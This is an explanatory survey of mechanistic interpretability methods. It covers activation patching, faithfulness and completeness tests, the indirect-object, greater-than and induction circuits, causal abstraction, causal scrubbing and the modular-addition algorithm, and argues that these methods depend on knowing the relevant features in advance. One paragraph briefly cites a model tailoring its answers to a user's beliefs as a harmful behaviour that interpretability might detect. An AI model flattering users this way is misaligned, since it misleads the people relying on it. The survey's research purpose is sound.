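# Limits of mechanistic interpretability when the relevant features and circuits are unknown

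## What does it take to explain one behaviour of a language model?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs. Researchers look for the internal parts responsible for a behaviour, describe what each part computes, and then change those parts to see whether the output shifts as the explanation predicts. Much of this research concerns language models, which predict how a text continues. The method has worked best on narrow, clearly defined behaviours, in large part because researchers must decide so much before the first experiment.

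A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest logit is its top prediction for what comes next. A good model gives "are" a higher logit than "is" after "The parents", and a lower one after "The parent". A behaviour is a regularity like this, defined by a set of prompts and a score. Subject-verb agreement is a narrow behaviour, because templates can generate the prompts, the answer is a single word and nobody disputes which answer is right. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses four such templates, ranging from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete" even though "managers" is closer.

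### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a common way of describing one comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). At each token's position the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream. The list begins as a code for the token itself, and every layer adds to it:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

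The stream is a shared channel that holds a running total and does no computing itself. Each part of the model reads from this total and adds its result back. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits.

Attention heads move information between positions. In "The athlete that the managers like", the information that "athlete" is singular can reach the end of the phrase only through attention. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks work on one position at a time and consist of neurons, each of which computes a single number. Elhage and colleagues also showed that the heads within a layer run independently and that their outputs add up, so an experimenter can remove one head's contribution without changing those of the other heads in that layer. Heads, MLP blocks and neurons are all components, meaning parts specified by the network's design.

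Any component can use the output of any earlier one, so the number of possible connections grows quickly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,324 connections between heads and MLP blocks in a model with 70 million parameters, and 80,581 in one with 410 million. A circuit is a subset of these parts and connections that is said to carry out a behaviour. The paper treats "circuit" as an operational term, because the circuit researchers find depends on how they draw the graph, select connections and measure success.

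### Features and superposition

A model's design is enough to list its components, but not to tell what they represent. A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the model represents internally, such as "the subject is plural". Researchers have never agreed on a much more exact definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered calling any function of the input a feature, but that would include odd mixtures like "cat plus car". They also considered limiting the word to properties that people understand, but that would exclude any that a network has discovered and people have not. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

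In November 2026, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defined a feature as a geometric structure in the model's activations (the numbers it computes on a given prompt) that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it, but left the mathematical form of that structure open. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists uses of "feature" for single neurons, for the nodes of a circuit and for directions, which are fixed patterns across many activations that can be present more or less strongly. It attributes this inconsistency to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) uses a distinction from philosophy to separate the content of a representation, which is what it represents, from its vehicle, which is the structure in the model that carries that content. For example, if the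 content is "the subject is plural", researchers usually guess that the vehicle is a direction.

Labelling a network's neurons one by one is not enough to explain it, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along its neighbour's direction. This interference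 is tolerable if the features rarely occur together.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when features outnumber neurons, there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own. How far the toy results apply to real models is less certain, as Elhage and colleagues said.

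A researcher therefore has to choose a granularity, the size of the units into which to divide the model. These units can range from whole layers down to single neurons and features. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to find the smaller units. They are separate networks that rewrite the model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

### Starting from the network or from a concept

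*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) breaks reverse engineering into three steps. First, researchers divide the network into parts. Second, they describe what each part does and how the parts interact. Third, they validate the description by testing whether it predicts what the network will do, including after an edit. If a prediction fails, they improve the description or divide the network differently.

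The description is a hypothesis until it passes such tests, and to be useful it must be precise enough that a test could show it to be wrong. The claim that something in the middle layers handles grammar rules out very little. It is more useful to claim that a particular head copies the subject's number to the position before the verb, because researchers can then predict which replacement should switch the verb between singular and plural, and where to make it.

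Sharkey and colleagues argue for working from the network upwards because a model may use methods that nobody would think to look for. Their example is a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock). It used a Fourier transform instead of adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

The opposite approach is to start with a human concept and look for where the model represents it. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from the model's activations. To find "plural subject", a researcher labels many sentences by whether their subject is singular or plural, then trains the probe on the activations from some layer. If a linear probe succeeds, its weights give a direction in activation space that corresponds to the concept. But researchers can probe only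 for concepts they can already define well enough to label. A successful probe also shows only that the activations contain the information, which the model may never use. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to suggest hypotheses and edits to confirm them.

In practice the two approaches mix. Researchers usually start the search for a circuit by picking a task and collecting examples of it, which Sharkey and colleagues count as a concept-based step. So a human idea of what the model is doing shapes the study before anyone examines its internals.

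### Activation patching

The most commonly used edit is activation patching, which replaces a part's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure, which takes three runs of the model. The numbers below are invented.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The parents", and the researcher saves its activations. The logit for "are" exceeds the logit for "is" by 3.
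2. In the counterfactual run, the model reads "The parent", a prompt that differs only in the respect under study. The same difference is now −3.
3. In the patched run, the model reads "The parents" again, but the researcher overwrites one head's output with its saved value from "The parent". The difference drops from 3 to 1.

That replacement accounted for 2 of the 6 points of difference between the two prompts, so the head probably carries part of the information about number. The researcher repeats the patched run for every head, or every neuron, to find which ones matter. Path patching, a refinement of this method, tests a single connection by changing only what one component passes to another.

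The score here is the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most among the common scores. Components add to the residual stream, so each tends to shift the logit difference by a fixed amount. Effects on probability are less consistent, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference also cancels out anything that raises both verbs' logits equally. However, an edit that only damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement.

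The example above removes a signal from the clean run, which tests whether a part is necessary. Patching can also restore a signal by putting a clean activation into the counterfactual run, which tests whether the part is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. The two tests can disagree. Suppose a component needs the right signal from both A and B. Removing either signal breaks the behaviour, but restoring only A does nothing, because B still has the wrong value. If either signal is enough by itself, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, and removing either one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that restoring a late component can bring back the whole behaviour, because its saved value already includes the results of everything computed before it.

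The choice of counterfactual prompt also matters, because patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts of the model that process the landmark, while activations from the Italian version of the sentence identify the parts that respond to the language. Patching will not reveal a part that treats both prompts alike, however much the behaviour depends on it.

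Ablation is the cruder relative of patching and removes a part's contribution altogether. It comes in three kinds:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. This is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside a network and may be a value that the rest of the model never normally receives.
- Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over a set of prompts. That keeps what the prompts share (a verb comes next) and discards what tells them apart, which is why *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) describes it as less destructive.
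- Resample ablation uses the part's activation on another prompt, so it amounts to patching in the removing direction.

All of these methods have drawbacks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) repeats the known objections to mean ablation: an average can be an unnatural state, its effect on the score is hard to predict, and it removes variation that other parts may rely on. The study still used mean ablation, after finding a stricter test much harder to pass. For patching, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends counterfactual prompts that look like ordinary inputs, because these keep the model's behaviour consistent.

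### How much does a circuit explain?

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. The usual measure is faithfulness, in the form that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, gave it:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the average logit difference, G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Subtracting m(∅) removes the score the model would get with no information about the particular prompt.

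If the full model averages 3.0, the fully ablated model 0.2 and the circuit 2.3, faithfulness is (2.3 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 2.1 / 2.8 = 0.75, so the circuit recovers three quarters of the behaviour. If the circuit leaves out a head that pushes towards the wrong verb and its score rises to 3.7, faithfulness becomes 3.5 / 2.8 = 1.25. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 0.20 for one circuit and 3.48 for another, both for sentences that readers tend to misread at first. The circuit that scores 3.48 is no better an explanation than one that scores 1, because it behaves quite unlike the model. Researchers often also run the reverse test, ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. If the circuit is complete, the behaviour should vanish.

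A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how it is measured. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) rescored the circuit from a well-known study of indirect objects and got lower values with resample ablation than with mean ablation. Ablating connections instead of whole components also changed the result. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a much larger effect of this kind when they kept every outgoing connection of the chosen components instead of only the selected connections, which raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. Faithfulness scores from two studies are hardly comparable unless both use the same type of ablation at the same granularity. Even a perfect score shows only which parts suffice to produce the behaviour, and any hypothesis about what those parts compute has to be tested separately.

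### What a study must fix first

Before any experiment, a researcher has to choose the prompts, counterfactuals, score and unit of analysis, and have at least a rough guess about the mechanism. For subject–verb agreement, most of these choices follow from grammar. Researchers can write prompts from templates, change the subject's number to make counterfactuals, and score the model by comparing the two verb forms. It is nearly as easy to guess that one part of the model detects the subject's number and another carries it to the verb. Marks and colleagues found roughly this mechanism when they traced agreement in a small model, using features as their units.

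Each of the five becomes difficult when the relevant features or circuits are unknown. One example is a model that adjusts its answers to suit the user's beliefs, one of the harmful behaviours that Sharkey and colleagues hope interpretability will help to detect. No template covers the prompts. Changing the user's stated opinion may also change the topic or the tone, and without knowing which features matter, a researcher can't tell which of these changes a patch has traced. The answer may run to several paragraphs, so no pair of tokens gives an obvious score. Whether to look at heads, neurons or directions depends on how the model represents the user's beliefs, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. The model might represent the user's opinion and defer to it, or it might just continue in the style of the prompt, and testing these two guesses requires different experiments.

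Marks and colleagues complained that earlier fine-grained methods "demand that researchers begin with the answer". Arora and colleagues note that, for many interesting behaviours, researchers may have no hypothesis from which to build paired prompts. They searched for important neurons using only the original sentences, without counterfactuals, and still found small, faithful circuits for subject-verb agreement. But to score those circuits, they compared the right verb with the wrong one, which required knowing the wrong one in advance.

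## What did the successful studies of narrow behaviours have to know in advance?

The best-known circuit in a language model predicts which of two names comes next. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (the person who receives the drink) and John is the subject, so the task is called indirect object identification. The circuit they found contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are spread evenly across 12 layers.

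They wrote 15 templates, such as "After B and A went to the PLACE, B gave an OBJECT to", and filled them at random from a list of 100 English first names and a short list of common places and objects. Every filler was a single token. Each template came in two versions, with the subject named first or second, so the model could not succeed by always repeating the first name. The score was the correct name's logit minus the incorrect name's, which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them.

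For counterfactual prompts, the researchers kept the template and put in three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, David gave a drink to". No name repeats, so nothing favours Anna over Peter. They also used these prompts to compute the averages for mean ablation, one template at a time. One name repeats in every original prompt, so an average over those prompts would have preserved the information that a name repeats. The design was therefore already based on a guess that the model's mechanism relies on the repetition.

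### Tracing the circuit backwards

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice, and saying the one that is left. Wang and colleagues worked back from the output and found attention heads that do roughly this.

They used path patching, which they introduced in this study. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later part of the model, so the measured effect includes effects that pass through other heads. To isolate one connection, the researchers ran the model on an original prompt and on its three-name counterpart, and saved both sets of activations. They then reran the original prompt, replacing the chosen head's output with its output from the counterpart and holding every other head at its original output. They recorded the value that reached the receiving end, either the final residual stream or a later head. In a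 last run, they inserted only that value and measured how much the logit difference changed.

Only a few heads in the final layers had a large direct effect on the logits, and patching three of them lowered the score sharply. These three attended mainly to the right name, drawing most of their information from its position. The researchers guessed that the heads copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, they took the model's early representation of a name, passed it through one of the heads and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The researchers called the three heads name movers.

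Something has to steer the name movers towards Mary and away from John. Path patching into the part of a name mover that sets where it attends turned up four more heads. When the researchers patched all four, the name movers gave more weight to John. These S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to John's second mention and pass on a signal that lowers the name movers' attention to him. The signal could carry the name itself or the place where it first stood, so the researchers built prompts that altered one and left the other alone. A simple sum fitted the results, with an average error of 7 per cent of the normal score:

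logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each signal counts as 1 when correct and −1 when reversed, and the name signal counts as 0 when it belongs to an unrelated name. The position signal matters more than twice as much as the name signal, which few people would have guessed from the three-step recipe. A final round of path patching led back to the heads that detect the repetition.

| Class of head | Number | Role |
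|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are ablated |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Lower the name movers' attention to the repeated name |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that a name has already occurred |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the repetition by a second route |
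| Previous token | 2 | Supply the induction heads with the preceding token |

The recipe doesn't predict the negative name movers or the backup name movers. The researchers speculated that the negative name movers make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce its training loss when it is wrong.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues applied three tests to their circuit. F is the average logit difference, M is the full model, and C is the circuit with all other heads mean-ablated. C∖K is C with a further set of heads, K, also ablated.

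Their measure of faithfulness was the plain gap between model and circuit:

|F(M) − F(C)|

The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87 per cent of the full model's 3.56.

Completeness asks whether the circuit has left out anything that the model uses. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism, either of which is enough by itself. A circuit with one copy is perfectly faithful, but if an experimenter ablates that copy, the circuit fails while the full model carries on. So the circuit and the model should stay close after any ablation within the circuit:

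|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of C

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, far too many to test. Random subsets gave small gaps, and so did removing one whole class at a time. The researchers then ran a greedy search that built K one head at a time to maximize the gap. It found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's score. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

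Minimality asks whether every head in the circuit is needed. For each head v, there should be some set K such that removing v as well makes a clear difference:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| should be large for some K

For example, with the other three S-inhibition heads already removed, removing the fourth lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.24. Every head passed, but the threshold was low enough to include the weakest backup heads, which changed the score by only about 1 per cent of its full value.

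A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness was not enough. This 13-head version, with no negative or backup heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit did. But it did much worse on completeness when the researchers removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. Both circuits failed about equally badly under the greedy search.

All three tests also cover only attention heads, because the MLP blocks stayed in place. When the researchers ablated every MLP block after the first, the score fell to −1.1, meaning the model preferred the wrong name. They left the role of these blocks to future work.

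The circuit did lead to one correct prediction. If the model relies on repetition, repeating the right name as well should cause more errors. After an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4 per cent of prompts, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence about John produced no such rise. The researchers conceded that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. In these prompts, the S-inhibition heads also attended to Mary's second mention, a behaviour their analysis had not covered.

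### What the researchers could settle beforehand

Wang and colleagues did not know the circuit when they started, but they knew a great deal about the task.

The researchers knew that the answer would be one token long, so they could score the model at a single position and trace back from there. If the answer were a paragraph, an edit that changed its first word would also change the input for every later word, and the edit's effect on the mechanism would be hard to separate from the effect of the new text. Even short numerical answers required carefully chosen prompts. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) tested GPT-2 small on prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and measured its preference for end years above 32. GPT-2's tokenizer splits most years into two tokens but keeps "1700" as one, so the token "17" would never be followed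 by "00" in ordinary text. The researchers therefore had to exclude every single-token year. They also had to exclude the highest and lowest remaining start years in each century so that every prompt had both a right and a wrong answer.

The researchers also knew in advance which wrong name to compare with the right one. The logit difference compares only these two names, although GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of only 49 per cent and much of its prediction concerns other words. This can make the model look more reliable than it is. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) allows only the two names as answers and counts about 1 per cent of its 60,000 prompts as errors, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the same model's accuracy on the task at 79.7 per cent. The prompts differ, but the choice of score probably accounts for much of the gap.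 If the score did not compare two given names, a circuit would also have to explain why the model produces a name at all. The 2022 circuit is not meant to explain this, since the three-name prompts used for comparison also call for a name.

The templates fixed the word order, so the researchers could treat "the second mention of the subject" as the same place in thousands of sentences. They averaged activations within each template because the same position could hold a noun in one template and a verb in another. Ordinary prose can't be lined up this way, and relying on templates leaves it uncertain how far a circuit extends beyond them. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traced circuits that choose between living and non-living continuations. These circuits transferred fairly well when the study changed only the sentences or only the kind of word to predict, but broke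 when it changed both. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds paraphrases to eleven standard benchmarks to vary the wording. Later work has found that the indirect-object circuit also varies with the prompt.

Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because a person can state an algorithm for it. With that algorithm as a guess, they had a possible role to test for each group of heads and knew what their counterfactual prompts had to remove. In one experiment, they patched the heads that detect repetition, using sentences in which a different name repeated in the same position. The score fell by less than 8 per cent of the drop they got from patching the S-inhibition heads. Researchers who used only such prompts, because they were thinking about which name repeats rather than whether one does, would have seen almost no sign of the repetition-detecting heads.

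Finally, the model was small enough to search by hand. The researchers could patch all 144 heads one at a time, average each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts, and repeat this at every stage. Even with the same model, Hanna and colleagues were short of computing power and used only 490 prompts for their search. When Wang and colleagues took a first look at the larger GPT-2 medium, they again found a small set of heads that directly affect the logits, but some did not attend to the two names, which suggested a more complex mechanism.

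### The other standard cases

Three more behaviours became common test cases. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) used all three alongside indirect object identification.

| Behaviour | Model | Prompt form | Output | Unit of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Two names, one of them repeated | The other name | Attention heads |
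| Induction | Small attention-only transformers; weaker evidence for larger models | Random tokens that repeat: A B … A | B | Pairs of attention heads |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | A start year, then the first two digits of an end year | Any two digits that make a later year | Attention heads and MLP blocks |
| Docstring completion | A four-layer attention-only transformer | A Python function, then a description of its arguments in order | The next argument's name | Attention heads |

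Greater-than fits the pattern least well, because many answers are right. Hanna and colleagues therefore scored the model by the total probability of all later years minus that of all the others. Their counterfactual prompts changed the last two digits of the start year to 01, which rules out almost no end years. The resulting circuit has a few heads that carry the start year to the end of the prompt and four MLP blocks that raise the probability of larger numbers, and it recovered 89.5 per cent of the model's score. Here, too, the researchers could get the right answers and a good idea of what to look for from arithmetic.

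Induction is the most general of the four, because it works on any tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads in different layers that can continue a repeated sequence. The first head copies information about each token to the position after it. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the second head, called the induction head, uses that information to find the earlier B and copy it. The researchers argue that such heads may also account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They supported this in small attention-only models by ablating the heads, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. In-context learning in this broader sense has no template and no single right token, and the claim about it is much less secure than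 the claim about induction.

### Searching under the streetlight

Sharkey and colleagues call this pattern "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. They object that researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define and study, and that success on these tasks gives a misleading impression of how hard it would be to find a circuit for an arbitrary task. They add that attempts to find arbitrary circuits have been less successful.

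The researchers have been open about this selection. Conmy and colleagues explain that a clearly defined behaviour gives a circuit that is easier to interpret than the mixture behind a vague one. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* picked the indirect-object task because it has a one-token answer, controlled templates and earlier studies for comparison. The dispute is over how much anyone can infer from the successes. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, published results make this harder to judge because many papers report selected examples or narrow sets of prompts and leave out their failures.

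Sharkey and colleagues also doubt that tasks defined by people are the right place to begin. They point to evidence that performance varies widely between prompts within one task, so a circuit can match the model well on average but describe its behaviour poorly on any single prompt. They suggest studying the model to learn how its work divides into tasks. Researchers would then not have to choose a task in advance, as they did in every study in the table above.

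The usual defence of studying simple cases is that researchers should calibrate their methods on them. Wang and colleagues compared their task to a model organism in biology, a species such as the fruit fly that many laboratories study closely because the findings often carry over to other species. Sharkey and colleagues accept much of this argument. They write that shared cases let researchers check new results against old ones, but that a field that studies only such cases may develop methods that fail in more realistic settings.

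Calibration against known circuits has been useful in practice. When Conmy and colleagues tried an automatic search on greater-than, it selected 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier manual work had found. Without that work, nobody could have told whether the 68 were a good choice. *IBCircuit* (2026) uses indirect objects and greater-than for the same reason. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which retrains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, uses the published indirect-object circuit to check that the original mechanism survives. Adhikari (2026), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained minimal transformers on the indirect-object task as a controlled testbed.

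But the published circuit is a weak standard of truth. It failed the hardest completeness test in its own paper, so a method that reproduces it exactly will also reproduce its gaps, and a method that finds something different may be an improvement. The circuit is also so well known that an AI agent that appears to discover it may be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads, gives numbers for individual heads, and cites published work. GPT-5 credits that work to Anthropic, although most of the researchers were at Redwood Research.

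The tasks have mostly not become harder as the methods improved, which weakens the calibration argument. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained an automatic circuit finder on four versions each of indirect objects, greater-than and docstrings, all in GPT-2 small. The seven behaviours held back for testing include subject-verb agreement, capital cities and multiple-choice questions, each with a short, known answer. *Circuit Condensation* uses newer models with up to 4 billion parameters, but it too needs aligned pairs of prompts and tests only four token-level behaviours: indirect objects, agreement, induction and docstrings. Induction is still the running case study in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and a central example in another 2026 survey, Sawant and Krejčí's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. Researchers have thus relaxed the limit on model size more than any other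 condition. In November 2026, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* observed that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

*The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which tests ways of evaluating interpretability research, is one attempt to go further. It combines replications of the standard circuits, including one in a small model trained on modular addition, with open-ended questions such as how a model represents and detects sarcasm. Researchers can at least compare a replication with the original study, but to study sarcasm they first have to decide which prompts count and what the model should have said instead.

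## Why can a precise hypothesis so often not be written down?

To write down a precise hypothesis, researchers have to say what the model computes between the prompt and the answer, in enough detail for an experiment to prove them wrong. Often they have no such hypothesis, including when they can agree on a set of prompts and a score, as they eventually could even for a behaviour like detecting sarcasm. If they do propose one, the experiments may support many other hypotheses equally well.

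### What a precise hypothesis contains

The theory of causal abstraction sets out what researchers would have to write down. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that a neural network is in one sense transparent, because anyone can read its weights and follow the arithmetic from input to output. But people lack a simpler description of that arithmetic that is both accurate and understandable.

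In this theory, a hypothesis consists of a high-level algorithm, whose variables stand for intermediate results, and a map from each variable to some part of the network. The hypothesis predicts the network's output after any interchange intervention. In such an intervention, a researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the activations of one part with those it has on another input, and makes the matching replacement in the algorithm. If the hypothesis is right, the network and the algorithm then give the same output.

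Stanford AI Lab illustrates the idea with a small network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it first adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, S1, and then adds the third. The map places S1 in a hidden unit called L3. To test this, a researcher takes two inputs:

- For 1, 3, 5, the algorithm gives S1 = 4 and a total of 9.
- For 4, 5, 6, it gives S1 = 9 and a total of 15.

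The researcher runs the network on 1, 3, 5 but gives L3 the value it had on 4, 5, 6. According to the hypothesis, the network should now output 9 + 5 = 14, which is the right total for neither input. Other hypotheses about L3 lead to other predictions:

| What L3 holds | Predicted output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 |
| The third number | 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 |
| The second number | 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 |
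| The first number | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 |
| The second and third numbers added together | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| The first and third numbers added together | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| The first and second numbers added together (S1) | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| The total | 15 |

An output of 14 supports the hypothesis, but one swap is not enough in general. If the output had been 12, two explanations would have fit it, and the researcher would have needed another pair of inputs to separate them. Researchers therefore try many swaps and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. A vague hypothesis, such as "the hidden layer does the adding", predicts none of the numbers in the table.

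The example is easy because the network has only three hidden units and the algorithm, addition, is familiar. In a language model, even finding where a variable is represented is hard. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets, and a variable might instead lie along a direction that involves many neurons. A method called distributed alignment search partly automates this process. It learns a rotation of the activations for which swapping values along a few of the rotated dimensions changes the output as the hypothesized algorithm predicts.

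But this method needs an algorithm first, because the algorithm supplies the right answers for training. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) note in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that no systematic method exists for choosing which algorithms to test. In practice, researchers think of a few and try those.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually changes one or a few variables. A hypothesis also implies that much of the network's information does not matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a stricter test that throws away all of that information at once.

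Suppose a network reads three numbers and has to decide whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C is irrelevant. Under this hypothesis, when the input is 5, 6, 7, the researcher can replace A's activation with its activation on 8, 0, 4, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. C's activation can come from any input. The procedure works backwards from the output and makes a random replacement of this kind wherever the hypothesis allows one. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

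Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this on the usual account of induction, in which two heads work together to continue a repeated sequence. In a two-layer attention-only model, on text where induction is likely to help, this account preserved only 35 per cent of the model's performance. The researchers then made three changes:

- They let the second head match three consecutive tokens instead of one.
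- They let it use more of the first layer's output at the current position.
- They treated three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token as a special case.

The revised hypothesis preserved 86 per cent. Although induction is among the best-understood behaviours in the field, its standard description had left out most of what affected the score.

A second test used a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses balances. According to earlier work, two heads check that the string begins with an opening parenthesis and has as many opening as closing ones, and a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The hypothesis preserved 88 per cent of performance when it included an account of how the first two heads do this, 84 per cent with an account of the third head instead, and 72 per cent with both. Each added detail permits more replacements,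 so the hypothesis has more chances to fail. The full hypothesis mixed activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

A vague hypothesis can therefore score very well. In the extreme case, a hypothesis that every part matters, along with all the information in it, permits no replacements, so it preserves 100 per cent of performance while explaining nothing. The score means little unless we also know how specific the hypothesis is.

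Scrubbing an incomplete hypothesis usually lowers the model's performance, because whatever the hypothesis leaves out gets random activations. But the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit, for example, make the right answer less likely, so a hypothesis that ignores them can score better than it should. Redwood Research also warned that the test cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. Unlike an interchange intervention, the test doesn't check that the output changes in the right way, because it makes only replacements that should leave the answer the same.

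Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later described the project's main contribution as negative results, which led the group to give up interpretability a few months afterwards. He thought nobody had produced, or would produce, a very faithful explanation of any model beyond toy ones. He suspected few people adopted causal scrubbing partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that the method had worked reasonably well on toy models, and the published explanation of modular addition had held up when tested with it.

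### An algorithm that nobody would guess

That explanation is one of the most complete in the field, and it describes something no one would have proposed. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The network first memorized its training examples. Much later, it abruptly began to solve new examples, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

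The network treats each number as an angle:

1. It converts the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency.
2. It multiplies these values to get the sine and cosine of the combined angle, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is right.
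4. It adds the results for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

One frequency would hardly be enough, because with k = 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. With all five frequencies weighted equally, that wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this. The network's weights and activations were periodic, and nearly all the structure in the input weights fell on six frequencies, five of which later layers used. Sums of the predicted cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits, and replacing the logits with those sums lowered the network's error on unseen examples. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the others improved it slightly.

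This understanding came only in retrospect, and it depended on conditions that don't hold for language models. The task has only 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could run them all and look for periodic patterns in the results. They also knew exactly what function the network computes.

Once somebody had found the algorithm, others could look for it elsewhere. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the idea from adding angles to combining other operations, such as reorderings of a list. In 2026, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* used analysis from the 2023 study and reported that an image-generating model trained on the same kind of sum also uses periodic features and trigonometric identities.

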